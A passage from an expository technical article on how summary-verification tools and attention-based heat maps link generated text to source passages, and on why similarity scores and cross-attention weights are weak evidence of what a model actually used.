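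They then compared the generated summaries with the reference summary. One generated summary correctly used the word "man", whose closest match in the reference was "Timothy", with a similarity of 0.21. A second "man" scored only 0.02. The invented name "David" also matched "Timothy" best, but scored 0.28, higher than the correct noun. Another model invented "Don McCullagh", whose two words scored 0.34 and 0.31. But the two words of another invented name, "Farai Sevenzo", scored −0.43 and −0.12. Vig and colleagues suggest this difference may come from biases in how embeddings represent names.

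This comparison shows a problem with using BERTScore to grade summaries, but it doesn't show that SummVis would link "David" to a passage in the article, since "Timothy" occurs only in the reference. When SummVis compares the summary with the article, it marks "David" in red. The embeddings could still produce a false match if the article contained other names. For example, "Mayor Daniels" in a summary might get a high similarity score with "Mayor Ortiz" in the article, and the red mark would then be more reliable than the score.

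### How Summary Explorer finds two sentences

Syed and colleagues collected summaries from 55 systems on three datasets: 45 systems for 11,448 CNN/DailyMail articles, six for 10,360 XSum articles, and four for 250 posts from the discussion site Reddit. A user chooses a dataset, a question to investigate and the systems to compare. The questions concern whether a summary covers the important content, adds anything new, or favors certain parts of the document.

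For each summary sentence, the tool finds two source sentences by shared words and two by embeddings. The lexical route has three steps:

1. Average the ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores for every source sentence, and take the highest-scoring sentence as the first match.
2. Delete from the summary sentence the content words that the first match already contains.
3. Search again with what is left, and take the best sentence as the second match.

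In the bridge example, the first search selects S1, which contains "council" and "bridge". Deleting those words leaves "The backed a $40 million". The scores are then as follows, with stopwords kept:

| Source sentence | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| S1 (approval) | 0.32 | Already matched |
| S2 (vote count) | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| S3 (mayor's opposition) | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| S4 (start date and price) | 0.21 | 0.25 |
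| S5 (opponents on cost) | 0.18 | 0.10 |

S4 scores only slightly higher than S5 in the first search. In the second, it scores about twice as high as any other sentence, because "bridge" no longer counts toward S5's score. The deletion step therefore suits summary sentences that combine facts from two places.

It also makes the second match depend on the first. The background sentence imagined earlier, "In 2019 the council backed a $30 million bridge", would be the first match, and deleting its content words from the summary would leave only "The a $40". If the software keeps stopwords, S2 and S3 then tie for the second match at 0.15 because each contains "the", while S4 scores 0.11. If it drops stopwords, S4 is the second match because it contains "$40". Either way, the tool leaves S1 unmarked, even though S1 reports the decision the summary is about.

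The semantic route computes a rescaled BERTScore between the summary sentence and every source sentence, then selects the two source sentences with the highest scores. It has no deletion step, so both matches can cover the same part of the summary sentence. If the article reported the approval twice in different words, those two sentences could both be selected, leaving out the price.

### Two errors in a crime story

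Syed and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two systems designed to use more new phrasing. In a story about a woman named Bennett, one system wrote that she "allegedly told her daughter that she was going to die". Summary Explorer highlights "told" because the word is not in the article. In the matching sentences, Bennett allegedly drove her daughter somewhere, and the victim said she had thought she was going to die. The system merged the two statements and attributed the victim's words to Bennett. A new word can also be correct, as in another summary that replaced "offenses" with "charges".

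The other system wrote that Bennett was "arrested on $10,500 bail", while the article said "released". The word "arrested" occurs elsewhere in the article, so a search for new words misses the error. Syed and colleagues found it with a different feature. This feature extracts simple statements of who did what from both texts and lists those in the summary that have no counterpart in the source, in this case "She was arrested". In the SummVis grid, the summary's sentence would probably count as extraction, since its words come from the article and keep their usual meanings.

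Syed and colleagues chose these cases as demonstrations and did not measure how often users find such errors. The cases do show that the reader still has to notice who said what to whom, even when the sentence matches bring the relevant passages together.

### Always two sentences, or sometimes none

The invented sentence "The council closed the library" has an average ROUGE score of 0.37 with S1, higher than the true summary's 0.32, because it is short and S1 contains "council" and two occurrences of "the". Summary Explorer always marks two sentences, so its lexical route would highlight S1 and one other, and a reader who saw only the colors could not tell the invented sentence from a well-supported one.

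A threshold can avoid this only if the score separates good matches from bad ones. With the scores above, a threshold of 0.30 would mark S1 for both summaries. If the software drops "the" and "a", ROUGE-1 between the invented sentence and S1 is 0.22, while the true summary scores 0.36 with S1 and 0.29 with S4. A threshold of 0.25 would then mark both relevant sentences for the true summary and none for the invented one.

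An unmarked article is ambiguous, however, because the source may contain no evidence or the threshold may be too strict to accept a paraphrase. SummVis reduces this ambiguity by putting "closed" and "library" in bold to show that those words are missing from the source.

Showing the best matches regardless of score can also help readers find errors. In the "told her daughter" case, the two source sentences exposed the error, and a strict threshold might have hidden them. A top-two display is useful as a list of passages to read, but it is a poor sign that the source supports the summary. Printing the score beside each passage would make this distinction clearer.

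### What the two papers claim about the models

SummVis compares texts without looking inside the summarizer, but Vig and colleagues suggest two plausible causes for the invented names. Two models trained on XSum put different names into the same stock phrase about letters from African-American journalists, so they may have memorized the phrase from the training data. Reference summaries with unsupported names may also teach models to invent names. Testing these explanations would require searching the training data or retraining a model.

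Syed and colleagues use stronger language, describing one view as showing "the parts of a document that are the source of its summary's sentences". It colors each source sentence by how many summaries contain a similar one, to reveal whether systems favor certain positions, such as the start of a news story. News articles often state their main point at the top and repeat it later, so a system could take that point from the later passage while ROUGE matches the summary to the opening. The colors would then show where similar content appears, which may not be where the system got it.

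Neither team removed any input to see whether the summary changed, so their highlights leave open which passages influenced the model.

### From research tools to current assistants

*Summary Workbench* (Syed, Schwabe and Potthast, 2022) extended this kind of display to texts that users supply. The tool can summarize them with 15 models and compare the results using 10 evaluation measures. It highlights shared words on request, and users can set the minimum length of a match and choose whether to ignore stopwords. SummVis also accepts new texts, but it supports only English, and its public demo now shows a runtime error.

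Similarity displays are still in use. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) describes software that helped annotators check facts in summaries by highlighting the 25% of source sentences most similar to each fact. A percentage rule also always highlights something, and it highlights more in a longer document, although this study capped the highlighted text at 2,048 tokens.

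Bölücü, Irons and colleagues (2026), in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets*, present SCILIRE, a tool that uses a language model to extract data from scientific papers into tables. For each answer, it retrieves three paragraphs using BM25, a word-matching formula that gives rare words more weight, and puts the matching words in bold. It separately compares each table cell with the paper character by character and shows how strong the match is. The reader therefore always has something to check, and the tool can also warn that the match is poor. The warning would not catch every error, since "$45 million" differs from "$40 million" in only one of eleven characters.

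Other tools also judge how a source passage bears on a statement. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, include SummVis and Summary Explorer among the predecessors of their system, which handles summaries of many documents. The system compares every summary sentence with every source sentence and arranges the documents by similarity. It then splits the summary into separate claims, retrieves evidence for each, and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or insufficiently grounded. These labels separate support from contradiction, which similarity scores alone do poorly. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes an interface called "attribution gradients" that also splits statements into claims and sorts the evidence into four categories.

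Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes an answer and a set of reference texts from a developer and cites the passages that support each sentence. The default citation threshold is 0.6, and a sentence counts as grounded only if the references entail all of it. In one example, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation because only Winslet was in *Titanic*. By the same rule, "The council rejected a $40 million bridge" should get none. The missing citation would warn readers but not lead them to S1, which shows what the council decided. The service also returns no citation for remarks such as "Here is what I found", which it labels as not needing a check. If an interface hid this label, these remarks would look the same as unsupported claims.

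One example in the documentation also seems wrong. For the sentence "It was released in 1997", the citation leads to a passage that mentions only 1912, even though the other reference text gives the release date. This may be a mistake in the documentation rather than the service's actual output, but it shows why a reader should open the citation.

In other products, the language model writes the citations itself. Anthropic's *Citations* describes software that splits a document into sentences before Claude reads it. Claude then writes its answer with references in a standard format, which the software converts into quotations and locations. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that the citations contain valid pointers to the documents. This rules out invented quotations, but a real sentence can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. When developers ask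 Claude to extract data fields, Anthropic advises them to check that each field has a citation, because the software does not guarantee one.

*TreeReader* (2025) describes a reader for academic papers that also asks the model for references and shows them when the user hovers over the end of a summary point. The model summarizes each section from the summaries of its subsections, so a statement near the top may have been rewritten several times and differ from the original text. Google's research assistant NotebookLM shows quotations as citations, and selecting one takes the user to its place in the source, according to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, when a notebook holds many sources, the assistant retrieves the most relevant information before writing its answer. If a source is very short, the citation refers to the whole document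 without quoting a passage.

Companies differ in what they claim these links show. Abridge makes software that writes clinical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. In *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, it tells doctors that selecting text in a note will show "exactly which part of the transcript it came from". This is a claim about the text's origin, but the instructions don't explain how the software finds the passage. The doctor can also play the original audio, which is a good way to check that the conversation supports the note, whether or not the model used that passage.

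Adobe more narrowly claims that the AI Assistant in its Acrobat document reader identifies the sentences "most likely to support" an answer. Adobe warns that a link may occasionally lead to an unrelated section, and the assistant provides no links when the question and the document are in different languages. Adobe's *View citations* states that citations in PDF Spaces, a feature for working with collections of files, point to the files "used to generate the content". Software can record which files it gave to a model, but that record does not show which files affected a particular sentence.

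In 2024, Google explicitly distinguished similar content from an answer's actual source in its instructions for a feature that checked answers from its Gemini assistant against web searches. A green highlight meant that the search had found similar content, though the linked page was "not necessarily" what Gemini had used. An orange highlight meant that the search had found either different content or nothing relevant, so contradicted and unconfirmed statements could look the same. Google's current *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes links to content "related to" parts of an answer, and some answers have no links.

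## Cross-attention weights as a map from input to output

ROUGE and BERTScore compare finished texts, so they don't measure how the summarizer worked. An encoder-decoder summarizer computes cross-attention weights every time it chooses a token, and a tool can save these weights and use them to color the article with almost no extra computation. Because the weights are part of how the model produces the summary, they are a more promising basis for claims about influence than text similarity. But they are one step in a long computation, and a large weight on a passage doesn't guarantee that the passage affected the output.

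### How the decoder computes a weight

The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The encoder turns the n input tokens into n vectors, h₁ to hₙ. The decoder then writes the summary one token at a time. At step t it has a vector sₜ, which represents the output so far. An attention head multiplies these vectors by three matrices learned in training:

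qₜ = sₜ W_Q (the query)

kⱼ = hⱼ W_K (the key for input position j)

vⱼ = hⱼ W_V (the value for input position j)

The query comes from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. The dot product qₜ · kⱼ measures how well the query matches each key. A function called softmax then turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1:

αₜⱼ = exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d_k) / Σᵢ exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d_k),

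where d_k is the number of entries in each key. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, zₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ vⱼ. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

Suppose the model has written "The council backed a" and is about to write "$40". Let d_k be 64, and let the query's dot products with the keys for "$40", "million" and the period in S4 be 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by √64 gives 2, 1 and 0. If we ignore all other tokens, softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

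Without the division, "$40" would get a weight above 0.999. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. Longer keys therefore produce larger dot products, which push softmax toward all-or-nothing weights and make the gradients very small during training. Dividing by √d_k keeps the variance at 1.

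A head's weights over the article add up to 1 for every output token, even for "a", which requires no information from the article. A heat map of raw weights therefore always highlights something, like a rule that always marks two sentences.

### From a million weights to one heat map

The original transformer has six decoder layers with eight heads each, so it computes 48 weights for every pair of output and input tokens. For a 400-token article and a 56-token summary, that is more than a million weights, but a heat map needs a single number for each input token.

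The usual solution is an average. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, write it for any chosen set S of layers and heads as

Ā = (1 / |S|) Σ Aₗₕ, summed over the pairs (l, h) in S,

where Aₗₕ is the grid of weights from head h in layer l. S can contain one head, one layer or the whole decoder. The tool must then choose which output tokens to explain, for example by averaging the rows for "$40" and "million". If it highlights whole sentences, it also has to combine the weights of their tokens. Adding them up favors long sentences, and averaging them can bury a single decisive figure.

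In an invented example with four heads, head 1 copies the figure from the article when the model writes "$40", and the other three put most of their weight on the article's final period. The rest of the weight is spread thinly over other tokens.

| | "$40" in S4 | "bridge" in S1 | Final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Head 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Head 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
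| Head 4 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mean of the heads | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Maximum of the heads | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Head 1 only | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Averaging the heads makes the period look like the main source of "$40". With 32 heads, of which only one copies, the average weight on "$40" in the source could fall to about 0.03. Taking the maximum keeps the copying head visible, but the period is almost as bright, and any head that attends elsewhere can add another bright spot. Using Head 1 alone gives the clearest map, but this requires knowing in advance that it copies. If a developer picks the head whose map looks best for a given example, the map will look plausible regardless of what the model did.

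Ignoring punctuation and rescaling the remaining weights would raise the average for "$40" from 0.23 to 0.66. That works here because the distracting heads all give high weight to a punctuation mark, which nobody would take for evidence. Averaging helps more when the heads' errors differ and partly cancel out. In an English speech-recognition model, Papi and colleagues found that the average over a layer's heads usually matched a saliency map better than the layer's best single head did.

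In translation models, the highest cross-attention weight can fall on punctuation instead of the source word being translated. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, averaged the heads in each layer of a German-English model and linked each English word to the German token with the highest weight. They compared these links with word pairs marked by people. In the best layer, 60.6% of the errors fell into three categories in which a word was linked to the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence token.

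The choice of layer also matters, because the decoder's state at each step starts from the word it has just written. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that early layers of a translation model tended to mark the source of the previous output word, and later layers the source of the next one. When the model writes "million", an early layer might highlight "$40". Matching the weights to the previous word reduced the error rate in the best layer from 47.7% to 29.8%. SEA-GUIDE, a method that tracks data fields in generated descriptions, also depends on choosing suitable layers.

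### Attention viewers

*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) presents a viewer that draws attention as lines between input and output words, with thicker lines for larger weights. One of its examples is a German sentence about long journeys that begin "when it gets dark in the streets". The model left out "dark" and wrote "when it gets to the streets".

The viewer showed a very thick line to "dunkel", the German word for "dark", at the step after "gets". The model had put most of its attention on the right word and still written "to". "To" and "dark" had nearly equal probabilities, and the search for the best full sentence had not covered "dark". When the user forced the model to write "dark" there, it produced the correct translation. A highlight based on attention alone would have presented "dunkel" as the source of "to". Seq2Seq-Vis avoids this mistake by showing attention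 beside the word probabilities and letting users change the model's choices.

For their 2017 pointer-generator summarizer, Abigail See and colleagues made a viewer that colors article words by attention weight. The summarizer can generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article, and the attention weights serve as the copying probabilities. If the model gives copying a probability of 0.8 and puts a weight of 0.9 on "$40", copying contributes 0.72 to the probability of writing "$40". In an ordinary transformer, the weight affects the output less directly, because it only scales a vector that goes through many further calculations.

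### Do heads have stable roles?

In *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) extended See's viewer to a transformer summarizer with four layers and eight heads per layer. They compared two copies trained on CNN/DailyMail from different random starting values. They summed each head's weights over all output tokens to draw one map per head for a whole summary.

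Some cross-attention heads favored locations, people, organizations or punctuation, but these patterns were much weaker in many articles. In a story about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong, a head that had seemed to focus on names did not. A tool therefore could not rely on the location head to trace place names.

The preferences also differed between the two copies. Only the first had a location head, while the second had two heads with a strong preference for verbs. The copies had almost identical average ROUGE scores, so comparing the overall quality of their summaries would not have revealed the difference. A tool that selects heads would have to select them again for every newly trained model.

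A second paper by Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), tested whether the summarizer needed these heads. The most specialized heads put about 30% of their weight on names, which made up about 10% of the words in the articles, so most of the weight still went to other words. The researchers switched off one head at a time and scored 1,000 summaries. ROUGE-1 changed by a statistically significant amount only when they switched off the copy head, which they had trained to copy words from the article.

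They then retrained the model with a penalty that favored shutting heads down. The model lost 34 of its 64 encoder and cross-attention heads, including the location head, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. All the heads that focused on neighboring positions remained. Their pattern is easy to describe, but it does little to explain why the summary contains a particular fact.

Baan and colleagues also replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. The heads became more specialized and their maps easier to read, and nine heads now made a significant difference when removed. But pruning removed even more heads from this version, 43 out of 64, including most of those that had specialized in names or parts of speech. One surviving encoder head attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

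ROUGE-1 can miss the effects of removing a head. A location head could determine which town a few summaries name without changing the average score. Other heads may also do the same job, so the model could have used the location head before its removal and managed without it afterward. Still, the experiments show that a neat pattern in a head's attention map is weak evidence that the summary depended on that head.

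### Context mixing

Every encoder layer uses self-attention to bring information from other positions into each token's vector, so a highlight on "$40" marks a vector that represents more than "$40". For example, the encoder may add information about "bridge" in S1 to the vector for "$40" in S4. The decoder could then use both sentences while attending only to S4, and the heat map would leave S1 unmarked.

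In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer encoder. They calculated how sensitive each vector was to small changes in every input token and converted the results into shares that add up to 100%. The median share of the token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the one at that position.

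The original token still contributed more than an equal share, which would have been under 2% because the test sentences averaged 58 tokens. A simple learned mapping could also recover the right token from 93% of the final vectors. Much of the mixed-in information came from nearby tokens, so mixing probably harms sentence highlights less than word highlights, except where a fact depends on a distant sentence.

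The measured amount of mixing also depends on which parts of a layer researchers include. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, which helps preserve the original token. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) includes this step and finds less mixing than earlier analyses of attention suggested. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a mixing score that covers every component of an encoder layer.

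A tool can correct for mixing by tracing the encoder's vectors back to the input. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) does this by multiplying each input token's contribution to each vector by that vector's contribution to the output. Suppose the decoder takes 90% of its information from the vector at "$40", and that vector is 50% "$40", 30% "bridge" and 20% "million". This route then contributes 0.45 for "$40", 0.27 for "bridge" and 0.18 for "million", and S1 appears on the map.

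### Large weights on small vectors

A cross-attention head outputs the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. For example, a weight of 0.85 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.085, while a weight of 0.10 on a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.

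Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured the length of the weighted vector. In BERT, the special token that separates two passages often received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest, so it contributed little. In their translation model, using weighted lengths instead of weights to link words reduced the error rate in the best layer from 47.7% to 41.4%. When they matched the links to the previous output word, the error rate fell from 29.8% to 25.0%.

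Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the end-of-sentence token had a value vector of almost zero length in every head they examined. They interpret attention to this token as a way for the decoder to skip the source and rely on the words it has already written. When they trained the model five times, one version used the final punctuation mark instead. The three heads that attend to the period in the invented example may also have been inactive. If the period's value vector had length 0.1 and that of "$40" had length 2 in all four heads, the period's mean score would fall from 0.65 to 0.07 and that of "$40" would rise from 0.23 to 0.46, so "$40" would be highlighted more brightly than the period.

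Different weights can also produce the same output. If one value vector is the average of two others, a head can put all its weight on that vector or split it equally between the other two. Brunner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output when the input has more tokens than each value vector has entries. With 400 input tokens and 64 entries, the weights for one output token can vary in at least 335 independent directions without changing the head's output. The proof doesn't make the weights the model computes meaningless, but it does mean that we cannot identify them from the output alone. This is one of several problems that researchers have raised under the slogan "attention is not explanation".

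### Words that need little from the article

The decoder adds the output of cross-attention to a vector that already represents the words generated so far, and its later layers also apply knowledge stored in the model's parameters. A heat map of cross-attention over the article shows neither influence. In an example from Ferrando and Costa-jussà, the word "gentlemen" in "ladies and gentlemen" depended largely on the English words before it. The model generated the rare name "Burtone" in three pieces. The first piece came almost entirely from the source, while the later ones also drew on the pieces already generated.

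Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, measured how often the summarizer BART could predict its next token without the article. They compared the full model's next-token probabilities with those of the same summarizer and of BART before training on summaries, giving these two only the summary written so far. Their distance measure adds up the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary, so it is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for completely different ones.

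On XSum news, both versions stayed within 0.5 of the full model for 17.6% of tokens. Many of these were words such as "of" and "the", but one was "Khan" after "Sadiq" in a summary about the London mayoral election. The article did mention Khan, so a highlight on his name would show good support for a word the model could have written without the article. For another 2.1% of tokens, only the version trained on summaries came close to the full model, which suggests that it had memorized phrases from its training summaries. About 70% of tokens needed the article by this measure.

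A close match shows that the article wasn't necessary for the prediction, although Xu and Durrett acknowledge that the full model may still have used it. Even so, the cross-attention weights for "Khan" add up to 1, just as they do for a word that the model could only get from the article.

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) divides the total influence on each token between the source and the words already written. The source's share falls as the translation gets longer and drops sharply for the token that ends it. Two equally bright rows in a heat map can therefore represent very different amounts of influence from the source.

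### Decoder-only models

A decoder-only model uses self-attention in place of cross-attention. Each head uses the same formula, but the queries, keys and values all come from a single sequence containing the instructions, article and summary. A mask prevents each token from attending to later ones.

The weights from a summary token back to the article no longer add up to 1, because the instructions and the summary's earlier words also receive part of that total. A low total for the article might indicate that the model used little of it to produce the word, but a tool that rescales the article's weights to make them visible will hide this. If the whole article gets 0.06 and "$40" accounts for 0.05 of that, rescaling turns the 0.05 into 0.83.

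If the model reads the article in order, the mask also lets each word's vector take in context only from earlier words. The vector for "$40" in S4 can contain information about "bridge" in S1, but not the reverse. Each layer attends to its own version of the article's vectors, whereas every decoder layer in the original transformer attends to the encoder's final output. An average over layers therefore combines weights on vectors that have taken in different amounts of context.

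Much of the weight in a decoder-only model can fall on the first token of the prompt, often a special start token with no meaning of its own. Researchers call a token that attracts weight in this way an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model went to the start token in a typical prompt. They also counted the heads that gave this token more than 80% of their weight on average:

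| Llama 3.1 model | Attention heads | Share giving the start token over 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1,024 | 46% |
| 70 billion parameters | 5,120 | 73% |
| 405 billion parameters | 16,128 | 78% |

Part of the reason is the mask. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first one, while the first cannot attend to any other. Its vector is therefore the same whatever article follows, so it can't carry evidence from that article. A highlighting tool can drop a start token without losing any of the evidence.

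Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks let heads stay inactive and so prevent too much mixing in deep models. One head in Google's Gemma 7B attended sharply to the previous token if it was an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The start token's value vector was very short, so the head added little when it attended there. In another test, replacing "greatest" with "best" in a prompt caused changes that spread much further through the model's vectors when the start token was removed.

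An ordinary token can also be the sink. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models without a fixed start token, the sink formed on whatever token came first. If a prompt to such a model began with the bridge article, the brightest word could be the "The" of S1, which has no special connection to the summary.

Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues consider them necessary for handling long texts well, and their small models developed almost none when trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report that changes to a model's design can suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. Future models may therefore produce cleaner heat maps, but a tool for current models has to check where the sinks are.

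Sinks can also occur within the material that a tool is supposed to highlight. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews research showing that, in models that process both images and text, sinks form on image patches that carry little information. It also cites an analysis in which a sink carries information about the whole input and affects the output. Removing every sink could therefore discard information the model used.

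Another approach is to choose the heads that respond to the relevant passage. Most heads in a large Llama model would not respond to it. The best method in the Newport County test selected heads this way. AT2 goes further and uses experiments that remove parts of the input to learn how much weight to give each head.

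## Tracking data fields with cross-attention in data-to-text systems

A short list of data fields is easier to track with attention than the contents of a news article. The fields have clear boundaries, and the output should mention all of them, so a person can check whether the weights picked out the right ones. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, used cross-attention to catch sentences that leave out a field. Their method, SEA-GUIDE, works with existing encoder-decoder models such as T5 and BART and needs no training of its own.

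They developed it on ViGGO, a dataset of 6,900 lists of fields with matching sentences about video games. One input asks the system to find out why the user dislikes a kind of game:

- RATING[poor]
- GENRES[vehicular combat]
- PLAYER_PERSPECTIVE[third person]

A good output would be "What is it about third person vehicular combat games that you find so distasteful?" It copies the genre and the perspective but rewords the rating, "poor", as "distasteful". A search for matching words would report the rating as missing, although the sentence expresses it.

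### How SEA-GUIDE finds a field

At each step, SEA-GUIDE looks at how much weight the decoder's attention heads put on each input token. Within a layer, it uses the highest weight that any head gives the token. It then applies three tests:

| Test | Layers | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim mention | First layer | 0.9 | Records the field with high confidence |
| Paraphrased mention | Mean of the lower half | 0.4 for T5-small, 0.3 for BART-base | Records the field with low confidence |
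| Omission, at the end of the sentence | Mean of all layers | 0.1 | Deletes a low-confidence record |

As in the translation model described earlier, the first layer puts most of its weight on the input word that corresponds to the word just written, and the verbatim test relies on this. For example, after T5-small writes "third", this layer puts a very high weight on "third" in the input while the model chooses the next word, "person". At each step of this test, SEA-GUIDE keeps only the largest weight and counts the field as mentioned if that weight exceeds 0.9.

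In higher layers, attention shifts toward information that is likely to come next. When T5-small is about to write "dis", the first piece of "distasteful", the input token "poor" gets a high weight. T5-small has six decoder layers, so SEA-GUIDE averages the highest weights from layers 1 to 3. If those weights for "poor" were 0.10, 0.50 and 0.75 (invented numbers), the mean would be 0.45, which is above 0.4, so SEA-GUIDE would record RATING as a low-confidence mention.

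The paraphrase test leaves out the upper layers because they often attend to several fields that could each continue the sentence. For example, after "What is it about", the fifth layer of T5-small attended equally to two fields because either could come next in the question.

Even in the lower layers, a field can get attention without ending up in the sentence. One input in the paper includes PLATFORMS[Xbox], but the model generated a question about multiplayer games that never mentions the Xbox. "Xbox" received attention at two points where a phrase about it would have fitted. It was also the only field with a high weight at the step where the end-of-sentence token had become the most probable next token. The omission test uses this pattern to delete false records from the paraphrase test, but it can't delete records from the verbatim test.

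SEA-GUIDE matches each token to its field by position and ignores the separators between fields, so stray attention on them can't count as a mention. For yes-or-no fields such as HAS_LINUX_RELEASE, it tracks the field's name, because the decoder usually attends to the name instead of the value.

The last step uses beam search, which develops several candidate sentences in parallel and normally picks the most probable one. From ten candidates, SEA-GUIDE picks the one with the fewest inferred errors and breaks ties by length-adjusted probability. For the game *The Room*, ordinary beam search chose "The Room is an excellent first person point-and-click puzzle game", which leaves out the genre "indie". SEA-GUIDE chose a candidate that included it.

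### Counting the errors

Juraska and Walker measure the result by the slot error rate ("slot" is their word for a field):

slot error rate = (missing + incorrect + repeated mentions) / all fields in the inputs.

A separate program, the slot aligner, counts these errors by comparing the finished text with the input. Its rules took dozens of hours to write. For a rating of "poor", it searches for listed alternatives such as "bad" or "lacking". For a yes-or-no field, it searches for a word such as "Linux" and checks for a nearby negation.

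The slot aligner can also choose among the ten candidates, so it is a useful comparison for SEA-GUIDE. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step.

| Dataset | Greedy search | Beam search | SEA-GUIDE | Slot aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO (video games) | 1.65% | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| E2E (restaurants) | 1.60% | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| MultiWOZ (seven domains) | 1.15% | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |

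E2E and MultiWOZ are fairer tests than ViGGO because Juraska and Walker tuned the thresholds on ViGGO. The drop in error rate on E2E looks especially large partly because beam search made more errors there than greedy search, but SEA-GUIDE's error rate is also far below that of greedy search.

The slot aligner's results are inflated because the same program selects the sentences and scores them. Juraska and Walker treat these results as an upper bound on SEA-GUIDE's performance. The remaining errors are cases where the aligner found no error-free sentence among the candidates.

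To check the grading, one author and another expert reviewed the errors that the aligner had flagged in the output of one model per dataset. Between 95% and 100% of these were real errors. They also searched samples of the output for errors of every kind and found rates close to the aligner's, but the samples were small. On ViGGO, they estimated an error rate of 2.19%, plus or minus 1.55 percentage points, so this check could not confirm a difference as small as that between 0.95% and 0.49%. The improvement is more convincing because it appears on all three datasets and for every model tested, although it was smaller for the larger models on ViGGO. T5-base went from 0.66% to 0.46% and BART-large from 1.78% to 1.41%.

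Some of the improvement may come from a preference for literal wording. With BART-base on ViGGO, beam search had an error rate of 2.04%. The verbatim test alone reduced it to 0.91%, lower than the 1.09% from all three tests together, but the text became less similar to the human-written references. A tracker that recognizes only copied words counts the value "poor" as omitted when a sentence says "distasteful", so it favors a sentence that says "poor". Adding the paraphrase test slightly reduces measured accuracy but allows more natural wording.

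### Errors that the weights miss

In one of the paper's examples, the input lists the game *RollerCoaster Tycoon* as available on Linux but not on Steam or Mac. The model generated "It is not available on Steam, Linux, or Mac," and SEA-GUIDE missed the error. This is the method's most common mistake, and Juraska and Walker observe that the decoder's attention to yes-or-no values is often low throughout the sentence. Attention to the name of the Linux field can indicate that the sentence mentions Linux, but it can't show whether "not" is correct.

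This weakness also undercuts an example that Juraska and Walker present as evidence that SEA-GUIDE is robust. For a game that isn't on Steam, a model generated a sentence saying that it was a bad game and "I really wish it was available on Steam". The slot aligner wrongly treated this as a claim that the game was available, while SEA-GUIDE accepted the sentence. But a method that tracks only the field's name could also have accepted the sentence if the game had been on Steam, when it would have been wrong.

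Other fields have a similar problem, because SEA-GUIDE never compares the word in the sentence with the value in the input. If the model attended to "poor" and then wrote "delightful", the paraphrase test would still record the rating as mentioned. Juraska and Walker say the method detects incorrect mentions as well as missing ones, but it can presumably detect an incorrect mention only when the wrong word comes with unusually low attention to the field.

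Repeated mentions are also difficult to detect, since the decoder may attend to a token at several steps even if the sentence mentions it once. Invented content is outside the method's scope, because Juraska and Walker see no reason to expect cross-attention to play a predictable part in producing material unrelated to the input. A description of the council's bridge could cover every field, add "over the Severn", and still have no inferred errors, because SEA-GUIDE checks field coverage, which is only part of factual consistency.

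### Is the model "aware" of an omission?

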